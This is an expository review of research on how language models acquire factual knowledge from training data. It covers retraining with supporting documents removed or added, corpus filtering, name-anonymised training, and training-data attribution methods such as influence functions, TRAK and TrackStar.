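### From the probability of a text to the use of a fact

An average over all the tokens in a document does not show which of them became more probable. In a document of 500 tokens, a gain of 0.0221 nats per token adds up to about 11 nats. If the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes only slightly more probable, and few answers are likely to change. If it falls entirely on ten tokens that state important facts, each becomes about three times as probable, which could easily change an answer.

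Some of the gain depends on the form of the text. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers in LaTeX, the markup language that many scientists write in, and measured the effect on text extracted from the PDF versions of the same papers. The effect was only 35% as large as on the LaTeX text (confidence interval 10% to 53%). The two versions share most of their content, so much of what the model learned must have concerned the LaTeX form. A factual probe differs from the training text much more than the PDF version does, since it is usually a single short sentence in new wording.

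Chang and colleagues' paraphrases come closer to testing factual knowledge, but the researchers measured only the probability of the expected phrase, not whether the model would produce it. They acknowledge that the relation between the two is unknown. A phrase can become ten times as probable and still be less probable than a wrong answer. Much of the gain in probability can also remain after the model stops giving the answer. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that facts a model could no longer state had kept about 69% of their gain in log-probability.

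An earlier experiment, *Retentive or Forgetful?* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2023), did score answers. It trained BERT and GPT-2 on one relation at a time, such as native language or manufacturer, and tested them on every relation after each one. Each relation had 10,000 facts, with five wordings of each fact. Models that started from random weights usually forgot a relation as soon as they were trained on the next, even after many rounds through the relations. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but retained more with each round until they stopped forgetting.

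The networks without pretraining probably got most of their correct answers about earlier relations from an answer prior. For almost every relation, the score was higher when its correct answers were more similar to those of the relation the network had just learned, with an average correlation above 0.9. For example, a network that has just learned countries' official languages can get some questions about native languages right by continuing to answer with common languages.

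The improvement in the pretrained models is better evidence that repeated training helps them retain facts, although the facts were real and some may have been in their earlier training text. It does not measure how much one exposure contributes to an answer, because the models were trained on each fact in five sentences per round. Researchers could test this more directly with Chang and colleagues' invented passages. They could ask the model questions about Zorgon's government at each checkpoint and compare its answers with those of a model that continued training without the passages.

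## Retraining models with the supporting text removed or added

Researchers can add a new text to the training data to see what a model can learn from it, but to find out whether a model relies on text that was already there, they have to remove that text and retrain the model.

An early test of this kind by Kandpal and colleagues supported a causal link, but it required training a new model from scratch without about 30% of the corpus. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that deleting this much text also changes how common many words are and which subjects the corpus covers.

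### Replacing documents in a short stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues made much smaller changes and reran only a short stretch of training each time. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and facts from ParaRel, which has several wordings for each relation. They kept 12 relations on which both models did better than chance and used one wording for each. The model had to choose the correct object from a list.

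They first looked for facts that a model had just learned, meaning facts it got wrong at every earlier checkpoint, right at this one, and right at every later checkpoint up to step 10,000 (step 30,000 for the larger model). This rule excludes many lucky guesses. It also means that the model got every chosen fact wrong at the start of the stretch of training, so any correct answers at the end must result from something that happened during it.

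The researchers chose two stretches of training for each model, each 500 steps long for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. The models learned between 62 and 367 new facts in each stretch. The researchers retrained each stretch on the original text, then without the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of a chosen fact, and then without the documents that mentioned either. They replaced the removed documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch, nearly always matching the number of tokens exactly. In a reverse experiment, they took facts that the model originally learned in the next stretch and moved the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object into the earlier one. They ran each version five times.

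| Change to the text | Documents replaced | Tokens replaced | Result for the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents with both names | 0.5–4.7% | 1.0–8.5% | Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7–66.5 points above the majority baseline |
| Remove documents with either name | 17.3–43.7% | 28.2–53.4% | The model no longer learned the facts |
| Add documents with both names | 1.3–9.9% | 2.5–18.3% | Accuracy rose well above the majority baseline but did not reach 100% |

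Accuracy on all the other ParaRel facts barely changed in any version, even when the researchers replaced about half of the tokens, so general damage to the model can't explain the effects on the chosen facts.

In another version, the researchers replaced the documents that mentioned both names with documents about the same relation but other pairs, such as other countries and their capitals. Accuracy fell by about as much as when the replacements were unrelated documents, so the model evidently needed text about the particular pair.

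### Why so much learning survived

Removing the documents that mentioned both names left much of the learning intact, possibly because the experiment changed only the most recent text. The model had already been trained on earlier documents about the same facts. If a model learns a fact through many small gains, as Chang and colleagues' experiment with invented passages suggests, the most recent documents may have contributed only the final gain. The remaining accuracy therefore does not show that the model could have learned the facts without any supporting text.

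But earlier text cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the documents that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, even with the earlier text still in place. Documents that mention only one of the names must have contributed something. They may state the fact indirectly or contain related facts from which the model can infer it.

Alternatively, a model may simply become less likely to give an answer that has not appeared in its recent training text. If 500 steps of training never mention France, "France" may drop in the model's ranking for every question, including those it could otherwise have answered. The stable accuracy on other facts is some evidence against this, but that group is large, and its average could hide a drop on the few facts with the same objects. A useful control would be to put the missing names back in neutral sentences, as Oji and colleagues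 did in their Persian experiment, where it did not restore accuracy.

Searching for two names is also a rough way to find supporting text. Nadkarni and colleagues used this search and two others to match documents to facts and questions, then had GPT-5 judge whether samples of those documents contained enough information to give the correct answer. GPT-5 judged that between 9.8% and 61.3% did, depending on the test and the search method. Human judgements agreed only moderately with GPT-5's, but both suggest that the interventions replaced many documents that did not state the fact.

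### Multiple-choice questions and repeated runs

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment to include questions that do not fit the form of a subject, a relation and an object. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and professional subjects, and two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ. For each question that a model had just learned, they replaced the 1,000 most relevant documents. They chose these in two ways, first by the words a document shared with the question and its answer, and then by the similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

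The table gives accuracy on the newly learned questions, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Original text | Word matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

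All the interventions lowered average accuracy, but it stayed well above the majority baseline of 25% to 28%. Word matching had the larger effect each time, and GPT-5 also rated the documents found by word matching as more relevant. So at least some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from relevant documents that the searches missed.

The researchers chose these questions because the model had answered them correctly at the end of the original stretch of training. When they repeated that stretch on unchanged text, the model got between 10% and 22% of the questions wrong (first column), so random variation between runs was enough to reverse these answers.

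After the researchers replaced the word matches for SciQ and retrained the 7B model, it missed 49.4% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. But it also missed 19.4% of them after retraining on unchanged text, so the replacement accounts for only 30 percentage points. The same issue affects any study that selects correct answers and then checks whether they survive a change.

Results also varied in the reverse experiment, in which the researchers added relevant documents for questions the model still got wrong. Retraining on unchanged text produced correct answers to between 12% and 21% of these questions. With the word-matched documents added, the 7B model reached 53.7% on MMLU, 34.5% on OpenBookQA and 59.4% on SciQ. The 1B model reached 47.1% on SciQ, but only 29.1% on MMLU and 22.7% on OpenBookQA, about what it would get by always choosing the same option. The documents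 clearly helped the larger model and helped both models on SciQ, but the smaller gains may reflect only better guessing.

### Filtering a whole corpus

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed supporting text from the entire corpus and trained new models from scratch, so the new models had never seen that text. They did this mainly to test methods that trace answers to training examples, but their pairs of models also show what happens when the supporting text is missing.

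The models have the same design as GPT-2, and those trained on the two larger datasets have 356 million parameters. These datasets were English Wikipedia, with 4.8 billion tokens, and a 5.6-billion-token sample of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The researchers tested the models on BEAR, the set of multiple-choice probes that Christoph and colleagues also used. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the correct object first in all three wordings of the question.

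They limited the analysis to supported facts, meaning those whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. Wikipedia had 3,221 of these and Common Corpus had 601. For each supported fact that the full model had learned, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both names. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that name appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. Without this limit, they would have deleted everything about subjects such as Europe. In total, they deleted 1.2% of the sentences in Wikipedia and 0.6% of those in Common Corpus.

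Accuracy on supported facts fell by 3.2 percentage points for Wikipedia (from 20.5% to 17.3%) and by 3.7 points for Common Corpus (from 18.8% to 15.1%). The counts for individual facts show that the models relied on the deleted text more than these small falls suggest.

### Gains and losses behind a small average

The next table compares the full and filtered models fact by fact. It includes a smaller pair that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on 1.3 billion tokens of Common Corpus. The percentages in the last two rows are calculated from the counts.

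| | Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | Common Corpus, 5.6 billion | Common Corpus, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both models | 2,404 | 458 | 224 |
| Right in both models | 398 | 61 | 33 |
| Right only in the full model (lost) | 261 | 52 | 40 |
| Right only in the filtered model (gained) | 158 | 30 | 12 |
| Change in accuracy, percentage points | −3.2 | −3.7 | −9.1 |
| Lost, as a share of facts learned by the full model | 40% | 46% | 55% |
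| Lost minus gained, as a share of the same facts | 16% | 19% | 38% |

The full Wikipedia model had learned 659 facts, and the filtered model lost 261 of them, or 40%. The overall average understates this loss for two reasons. First, the full model already got most of the 3,221 facts wrong, so deleting text could not lower accuracy on them, and the researchers did not target them. Second, the filtered model got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong, which offset more than half of the losses.

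However, 40% probably overstates the effect of the filter. The researchers trained one model of each kind, starting from the same weights but with the text in a different order. Some answers would have changed from right to wrong without any filtering, as they did when Nadkarni and colleagues retrained on unchanged text.

The gains make it possible to estimate how many of the losses the filter caused. If two models train on the same text and differ only by chance, about as many facts should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The filter did not target the 158 gained facts, because the full model had them wrong. If these gains are due to chance, chance should also account for about 158 of the 261 losses. That leaves about 103 losses due to the filter, or 16% of the facts the full model had learned.

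Sindlinger and colleagues explain the gains differently. Deleting sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" to questions about other capitals, so Prague may now come first for the Czech Republic. If the gains arose this way, chance played a smaller part and the filter caused more of the losses. The average effect per fact the Wikipedia model had learned is therefore probably between 0.16 and 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.19 to 0.46 for the larger Common Corpus model. A second model trained on the full text, in yet another order, would show how many losses to expect by chance and could narrow both ranges considerably.

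The same distinction affects the researchers' comparison of facts with grammar. They also filtered out sentences containing words such as "ever" and "anymore", which normally need a negative context, and tested whether models still preferred "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore". In the larger Common Corpus models, accuracy fell by 32 points, from 86% to 54%, compared with 3.7 points for facts. But the full model had learned 86% of the grammar items and only 18.8% of the facts, so the net losses were 37% and 19% of what it had learned. By this measure, the grammatical pattern depended about twice as much on the deleted text as the facts did, rather than nine times as much.

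### How far to trust the filtering result

The size of the fall also depends on the scoring method. Sindlinger and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence, which favours short names because they have fewer tokens. When they divided the sum by the number of tokens, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points for Wikipedia and rose by 1.5 points for Common Corpus. This second comparison is a weaker test, because accuracy was below 9% for all four models and the filter had targeted the facts that the full models answered correctly under the first method. Still, a result that changes this much with the scoring is weak evidence by itself.

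The filters were also incomplete, because they accounted for alternative names and words like "Polish" but not for pronouns and other indirect mentions of the kind that Gottesman and colleagues tracked. Some of the 398 facts that both models got right may have survived because of sentences with such mentions. For a name that appeared in 30,000 or more sentences, the training data also kept every sentence that did not mention the other name.

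If guesses in the three wordings are independent, a model has about a 0.04% chance of guessing a fact correctly in all three, so chance alone can explain few of the surviving facts. But a model with an answer prior tends to give the same answer in every wording, so requiring all three answers to be correct does little to remove guesses based on that prior.

### Training without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) made a more extreme change. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations throughout the corpus with labels such as "PERSON184" and trained models from scratch. The same person has a different label in each document, so a model cannot combine facts about that person from different documents. They left dates and quantities in the text.

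For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design on the original text. They trained both models at sizes from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 20 billion tokens. When the models had to answer from memory, those trained without names scored close to chance at every size.

This seems to be the clearest evidence that factual recall depends on text that names the subject, but part of the result follows from the design, because the researchers also replace names in the questions. "Where was Dante born?" becomes a question about the birthplace of an unidentified person, which nobody could answer without more information. A model trained on the original text would presumably fail on it too. Measuring how much the training text contributed would require comparing the two models on the same version of the question.

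The intervention left other abilities intact. Cohen and colleagues gave the models further training on each type of question, then tested them on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. With 20 billion tokens of training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model without names scored 56.7% on SQuAD, a reading test, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary model. The models without names had therefore learned to read and answer questions, so their failure to answer from memory can't be due to poor language ability.

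The removal was not quite complete. In a check of 50 documents, the name-finding program missed about 13% of the mentions, mostly of rare names. Descriptions can also identify someone without a name, as in the researchers' example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. Because recall was so poor anyway, the researchers conclude that these remnants had little effect. This is plausible for the missed mentions, but a question with the name removed would not reveal what the model had learned from them.

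### Deleting facts from a database

Some models keep most of their facts outside the network. A limited memory language model learns during pretraining to look up facts in a database of subject, relation and object records. A developer can then delete a record without retraining the model. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether a released model with 382 million parameters still gave the answer after the record was deleted.

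They asked each question under three conditions:

- The record is in the database and the model can look it up.
- The researchers have deleted the record, along with versions that use other names for the same things, but the model can still search the rest of the database.
- They have deleted the same records and switched off the search.

The third condition tests whether the fact is stored in the model's weights. Comparing it with the second condition shows whether the model can recover the answer from other records. Raeesi and Roed ran 12,228 such tests using six styles of prompt, the model's own database and twelve small databases they built.

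With the search switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests, or about 13 times in total. With the search on, the result depended mainly on which other records were in the database:

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, search on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain record for each fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Records under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
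| Similar records with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Other records with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In one example, the researchers deleted the record giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but another record still listed the city as the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States". The search returned this record, and the model still answered Washington, D.C. This overdetermination is easy to observe because the researchers can see which record the model received. In databases with records of this kind, the model kept about two-fifths of its original accuracy after deletion.

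The search settings may have increased these numbers, because the program returned the closest record even when none was similar enough to the question. A stricter program would have left the model without a record more often.

The 0.11% figure is strong evidence that the model does not state deleted facts from memory, but weaker evidence that it has not stored them. Pretraining taught the model to take its answers from the database, so when the search is off and a lookup returns "unknown", the model might repeat that even if its weights contain the fact. Because the experiment deletes facts only after training, it also cannot show what the model would have learned from different training text, which is what the per-fact effect measures.

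### What each kind of removal leaves open

The four experiments differ in how far they narrow down the three explanations for a small effect: poor retention, other causes and generalisation.

| Experiment | What survived the removal | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nadkarni and colleagues, documents with both names | Much of the new learning | Other causes and generalisation, as well as earlier supporting text |
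| Sindlinger and colleagues, filtered corpora | More than half of the learned facts, except in the smallest pair | Poor retention for facts that both models got wrong, and the other two for facts that both got right |
| Cohen and colleagues, all names replaced | Reading ability, but almost no recall | All three, because the questions have lost their names too |
| Raeesi and Roed, deleted records | Answers that the model could recover from similar records | Facts that the model has stored but does not state |

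Nadkarni and colleagues largely ruled out poor retention by choosing facts that a model kept getting right for thousands of steps. But poor retention may be the main reason for the small average in the filtered corpora. The full Wikipedia model got about 80% of the supported facts wrong, although each pair of names had appeared together in at least ten sentences. It may have forgotten these facts, never learned them, or learned them too weakly to answer in all three wordings. The researchers tested only the finished models, so their results cannot distinguish these cases.

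Answer priors and inference from related facts are harder to tell apart. The best test cases are the 398 facts that both Wikipedia models got right, since the filtered model did so without most of the supporting text. Replacing the subject with an invented name would help to identify answer priors, and deleting related facts before retraining would test for inference. But each further deletion removes more text about the subject, and the model may barely recognise the name once everything that could be used to infer the answer is gone.

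## Tracing a factual answer back to training examples

To delete the text that supports a fact, researchers must first identify it, usually by searching for names. Training-data attribution can find influential text that such a search would miss, because it scores each training example by its estimated effect on the model's answer. Most attribution methods need only one trained model or a few, so they take far less compute than retraining. But the scores are estimates, and it is often unclear how well they predict the effect of retraining without those examples.

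### From leave-one-out retraining to influence functions

The most direct way to measure the effect of one training example is to train the model again without it, which is called leave-one-out retraining. Doing this for every passage in a corpus of a million would take a million extra training runs.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the result without retraining by adapting a technique from robust statistics. They work with the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a text. If a query consists of a prompt and an answer, a lower loss on the query means that the model finds the answer more probable. The derivation has four steps:

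1. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over all n training examples.
2. If one example z counts slightly more than the others, this minimum moves, and calculus gives the direction and distance.
3. Removing z is the same as reducing its weight by 1/n, so the same calculation estimates how the model's weights would change without z.
4. The gradient of the loss on the query q converts this change in the weights into a change in the loss on q.

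The resulting score is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

and removing z should raise the loss on the query by about influence(z, q) / n. A positive score therefore means that z made the answer more probable. (Koh and Liang write the formula with the opposite sign.) Each factor has its own role:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training loss. It lists how much the loss on the training example would change with a small change in each weight, and so determines how training on the example moves the weights. It is close to zero if the model already predicts the example well.
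- ∇L(q) is the gradient of the query loss. It shows which weights affect the answer, and in which direction.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where the curve is steep, the other training examples hold the weights in place, so removing z changes little. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, lowers the score in these directions and raises it where the other examples offer little resistance.

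Suppose a model has only two weights and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has the gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. But if the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, dividing by it changes the scores to 2/10 = 0.2 for A and 1/1 = 1 for B. The first weight would stay near its present value without A because many other examples also keep it there, whereas B has a large share in setting the second weight.

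Because of the Hessian, the formula should also give a sentence a low score if thousands of others teach the model the same fact, even if the model relies heavily on all those sentences as a group.

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest scores for one test image, removed them one at a time, and retrained the classifier after each removal. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. The Hessian was essential in a similar classifier that distinguished ones from sevens. Without it, every training image of a seven seemed to help the classifier recognise a test seven, although many of them made this harder.

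### Why the assumptions fail in neural networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Both assumptions hold for Koh and Liang's linear classifier but usually fail for neural networks, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions. A Hessian with flat directions has no inverse, and downward curves can make the formula's prediction meaningless.

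*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) reports that critics found the formula approximates leave-one-out retraining less well as networks become deeper and wider. It also describes two repairs that other researchers proposed in 2022. One replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that never curves downwards. The other replaces leave-one-out retraining as the standard of comparison with a modified form of retraining that keeps the model close to its current state. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the repaired formula no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out, and that leave-one-out effects are sensitive to random variation between training runs.

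The Hessian is also so large that researchers have to approximate it. For a model with a billion weights, it has a billion times a billion entries. One common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and represents its curvature by two much smaller matrices. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that avoids calculating the inverse Hessian, which its developers consider intractable at their scale. The system instead retrieves training text that is similar in meaning to the output, and the developers do not claim that removing this text would change the output.

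### The first fact-tracing benchmark

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built a benchmark to test whether attribution methods can find where a model learned a fact. They further trained an existing model, mT5, on Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts each sentence states. They then selected facts the model answered correctly only after this training, and counted the sentences that state each fact as the correct sources.

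The study compared three methods. TracIn takes the dot product of the gradients of the query and the training example at several checkpoints, without using a Hessian. The embedding method compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. BM25, a standard search method that does not use the model, ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

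The score is the mean reciprocal rank. For each query, a method gets 1 if its highest-ranked correct source comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table gives each method's best result on real facts and on invented ones.

| Method | Real facts, mean reciprocal rank | Invented facts, mean reciprocal rank | Invented facts, correct sources in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.877 | 52.0% |
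| TracIn | 0.624 | 1.000 | 99.5% |
| Embeddings | 0.643 | 0.996 | 97.1% |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 0.677 | 1.000 | 98.1% |

On real facts, simple word matching outperformed every method that had access to the model. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this partly to saturation. The model had read all of Wikipedia in pretraining, so it may have nearly learned even the facts it got wrong. Further training on a sentence stating such a fact then changes the model little, and the gradients contain little information about where the fact came from.

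The invented facts concern numbered subjects such as "entity-4", which the model could not have known about. Training raised its accuracy on them from 0 to 81%, and the gradient method then found the sources almost perfectly. This is consistent with saturation, but each name also appears in four forms, with Arabic or Roman numerals, and the relations are paraphrased. This variation makes word matching harder, so novelty may explain only part of the reversal.

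The benchmark also assumes that a model learns a fact from the sentences that state it. If the model learned the fact some other way, an accurate attribution method would get a low score.

### Removing the sentences that state the fact

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by retraining. Their method, also called TRAK, treats a trained network's output as changing linearly with small changes in its weights. This reduces the problem to logistic regression, a simple statistical model with a reliable leave-one-out formula. TRAK also compresses the gradients and averages its results over several trained models.

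On the same benchmark, with a smaller version of mT5, TRAK scored 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. Park and colleagues then took 50 queries that the model answered correctly and removed three different sets of Wikipedia text from the further training, one at a time. Averaged over eight models, accuracy on the queries changed as follows:

| Text removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
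| Text with the highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Text that states the facts, according to the benchmark | 12% |
| Text most similar to the queries, according to BM25 | 10% |

Removing the text that states the facts did about a third as much damage as removing the text that TRAK identified. This is stronger evidence than any ranking, because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect.

Park and colleagues suggest three reasons. The benchmark may have missed some sentences that state a fact, though they doubt that such errors alone could explain so large a difference. The model may have combined other facts, for example that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It may also have learned from the form of a sentence, for example by reading "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" and working out that a person from Korea is Korean.

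Another possible explanation is that the model had already partly learned the facts from Wikipedia during pretraining. It may then have needed the further training mainly to learn how to state them, which it could learn from text about other subjects. The 12% fall measures reliance on the supporting text only during the further training.

Park and colleagues conclude that finding text that supports an answer is a different task from finding the text that caused the model to give it. A search engine can do the first without access to the model.

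### TrackStar and the tail-patch test

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) studied the same distinction at the scale of pretraining. It calls finding examples that entail a fact "attribution" and finding examples that change the model's prediction "influence". An example can entail a fact without changing the prediction, or the reverse. (This is a different team from the Chang and colleagues who inserted invented passages into OLMo's training.)

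They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compares the gradients of a passage and a query after several corrections:

- It divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size, so that a few weights with large gradients do not dominate.
- It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers, which it can store and reuse for every later query. Even so, the index for C4 takes up 87 terabytes.
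- It applies an approximate Hessian that reduces the influence of features common to all the queries, such as the wording of the prompts.
- It scales every gradient to the same length. Without this step, the highest scores often go to long, irrelevant passages.

Removing passages and retraining an 8-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so the study used a "tail-patch" test. The test starts from the finished model, takes one more training step on a single retrieved example, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The study repeated this separately for each of the top ten examples for a query and averaged the results over 5,415 facts.

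They ran the test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they state, and then on all of C4, where they used another language model to check whether each passage entailed the fact. Gecko, in the table below, is a separate model that compares texts by meaning.

| Examples chosen by | Wikipedia: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: change in probability |
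|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations of the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding text that entails the fact, but TrackStar's examples had a much larger effect on the model. On average, each fact had only about 2.5 annotated sentences known to state it, so most of BM25's top ten must have been other text. The annotated sentences therefore give the most informative comparison. They raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's examples.

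However, the test favours gradient methods. One small training step on a passage changes the loss on a query roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, which is what TrackStar estimates. TrackStar and the test also use the same finished model. A successful result shows that the approximations work, but not that the chosen passages originally taught the model the fact.

A method that succeeds in a small test can also fail when it has to search the full training set. With 300 alternatives per query, TRAK scored 0.401, close to its published result. When it had to search all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001, and its top examples slightly lowered the probability of the correct answer.

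### Larger models and the passages TrackStar found

TrackStar's top examples were more likely to entail the fact in larger models and later in training. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. This trend concerns which examples rank highest, and the two kinds did not fully converge even in the largest model, which produced the results in the table. The trend may also partly reflect the estimator. For example, if a larger model represents subjects more distinctly, its gradients may separate relevant from irrelevant passages more clearly.

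For facts whose subject and object are named together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of the top examples entailed the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of either name. Overall, 62% contained at least part of the answer, which suggests that many of them made the model more likely to give that answer in general.

For rarer facts, partial matches were more common. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a biography of a different man named Alemayehu. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, perhaps because it associated the name with Ethiopia. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which is good evidence that he spoke Dutch but does not entail it. These examples illustrate two of the explanations for a small per-fact effect, guessing from a name and inferring from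 a related fact.

Some top-ranked passages had no apparent connection to the query. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, TrackStar ranked an announcement for a podcast about comics and films first.

The largest model got 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong. The researchers traced these wrong answers too, and for 28.5% of them, the top ten passages included one that entailed the answer. Many of these answers were in fact acceptable, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. Partial matches were much more common among the other passages, which again suggests that the model was guessing.

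### Tracing facts that filtering had removed

Sindlinger and colleagues had a better way to choose test cases because they had trained pairs of models, one with the supporting text and one without it. They traced only facts that the first model had learned and the second had not. For each fact, they mixed the sentences deleted from the second model's training data with a fixed sample of five million others, then tested whether influence functions could identify the deleted ones.

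Each sentence's score was its influence on a correct statement, such as "Paris is in France", minus its influence on a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". The subtraction should cancel out effects on the wording the two statements share. With the best method, 35% of the top ten sentences contained both names from the correct statement for the Common Corpus model, and 26% did for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best on facts, followed closely by K-FAC, and a method without a Hessian did worst.

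These percentages are low but far above chance. If 50 sentences in a pool of five million name both the subject and the object, a random choice would fill only 0.001% of the top positions with them. The scoring was also stricter than the filter, which had deleted sentences with only one of the names unless that name was too common. Removing some of the sentences counted as misses may therefore have contributed to the loss of the fact.

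The researchers then categorized the top ten sentences that K-FAC found for the Wikipedia model. Of these, 66% named only the subject or only the object, and 19% named both. Sentences with one name are far more common in the corpus, so they could have more influence in total even if each contributes little.

Part of this result probably comes from the method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these mentioned one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues think these fragments probably ranked so high because TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight when the text is very short.

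The choice of facts may also have lowered the scores. The filtered Wikipedia model may have lost many of these facts by chance rather than because of the filter. For those facts, there is no reason to expect the deleted sentences to rank highest.

### Factual questions and reasoning questions

The evidence so far suggests that factual answers depend on a wide range of text, but on more specific documents than answers to reasoning questions do. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced both kinds of answer in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They ranked five million documents from the pretraining data by influence,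 using a variant of K-FAC.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. Answers to the reasoning questions almost never appeared there, even when the sample contained them. The influential documents for these questions tended to show the method instead, for example with a formula or code for calculating a slope.

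A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, whereas each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents. Individual documents also influenced factual answers more than reasoning answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying general procedures rather than simply retrieving solutions.

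This contrast supports the idea that models need particular texts to answer factual questions, and the comparison between the two kinds of question is more convincing than either percentage alone. The five million documents were only a sample, so the text that taught a model a given fact may have been missing. The larger model's lower figure may have little to do with its size, since the two models shared only 16 of their 40 factual questions and each had answered half of its questions wrongly, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the TrackStar trend.

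Ruis and colleagues also had to use the probability of the answer instead of accuracy, because influence functions require a quantity that changes smoothly. To check this substitution, they removed influential documents from a smaller, later stage of training and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the method, but it isn't direct evidence that the method works for facts learned in pretraining.

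### Indirect evidence, faulty scores or facts already learned

If text that states a fact has a small measured influence, the model may have relied on indirect evidence. TRAK's removal experiment is the best support for this, because it measured actual changes in accuracy. The retraining experiments with OLMo and with Persian text also support it, since also deleting text that mentioned only one of the names in a fact reduced performance further. But the TRAK experiment covered only 50 queries and used a model already trained on Wikipedia, so it is weak evidence about how models first learn facts.

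The scores may also be wrong, which probably explains the podcast announcement and the sentence fragments. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in a study by Coalson and others, who tried to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%, because the document scores mixed the effect of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated unusual words. When the researchers scored individual tokens, corrected for these effects and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The gradients contained useful information that was obscured when they were summed over whole documents. TrackStar also sums gradients over whole passages, and its developers suspect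 that this is why long or repetitive passages sometimes rank too high.

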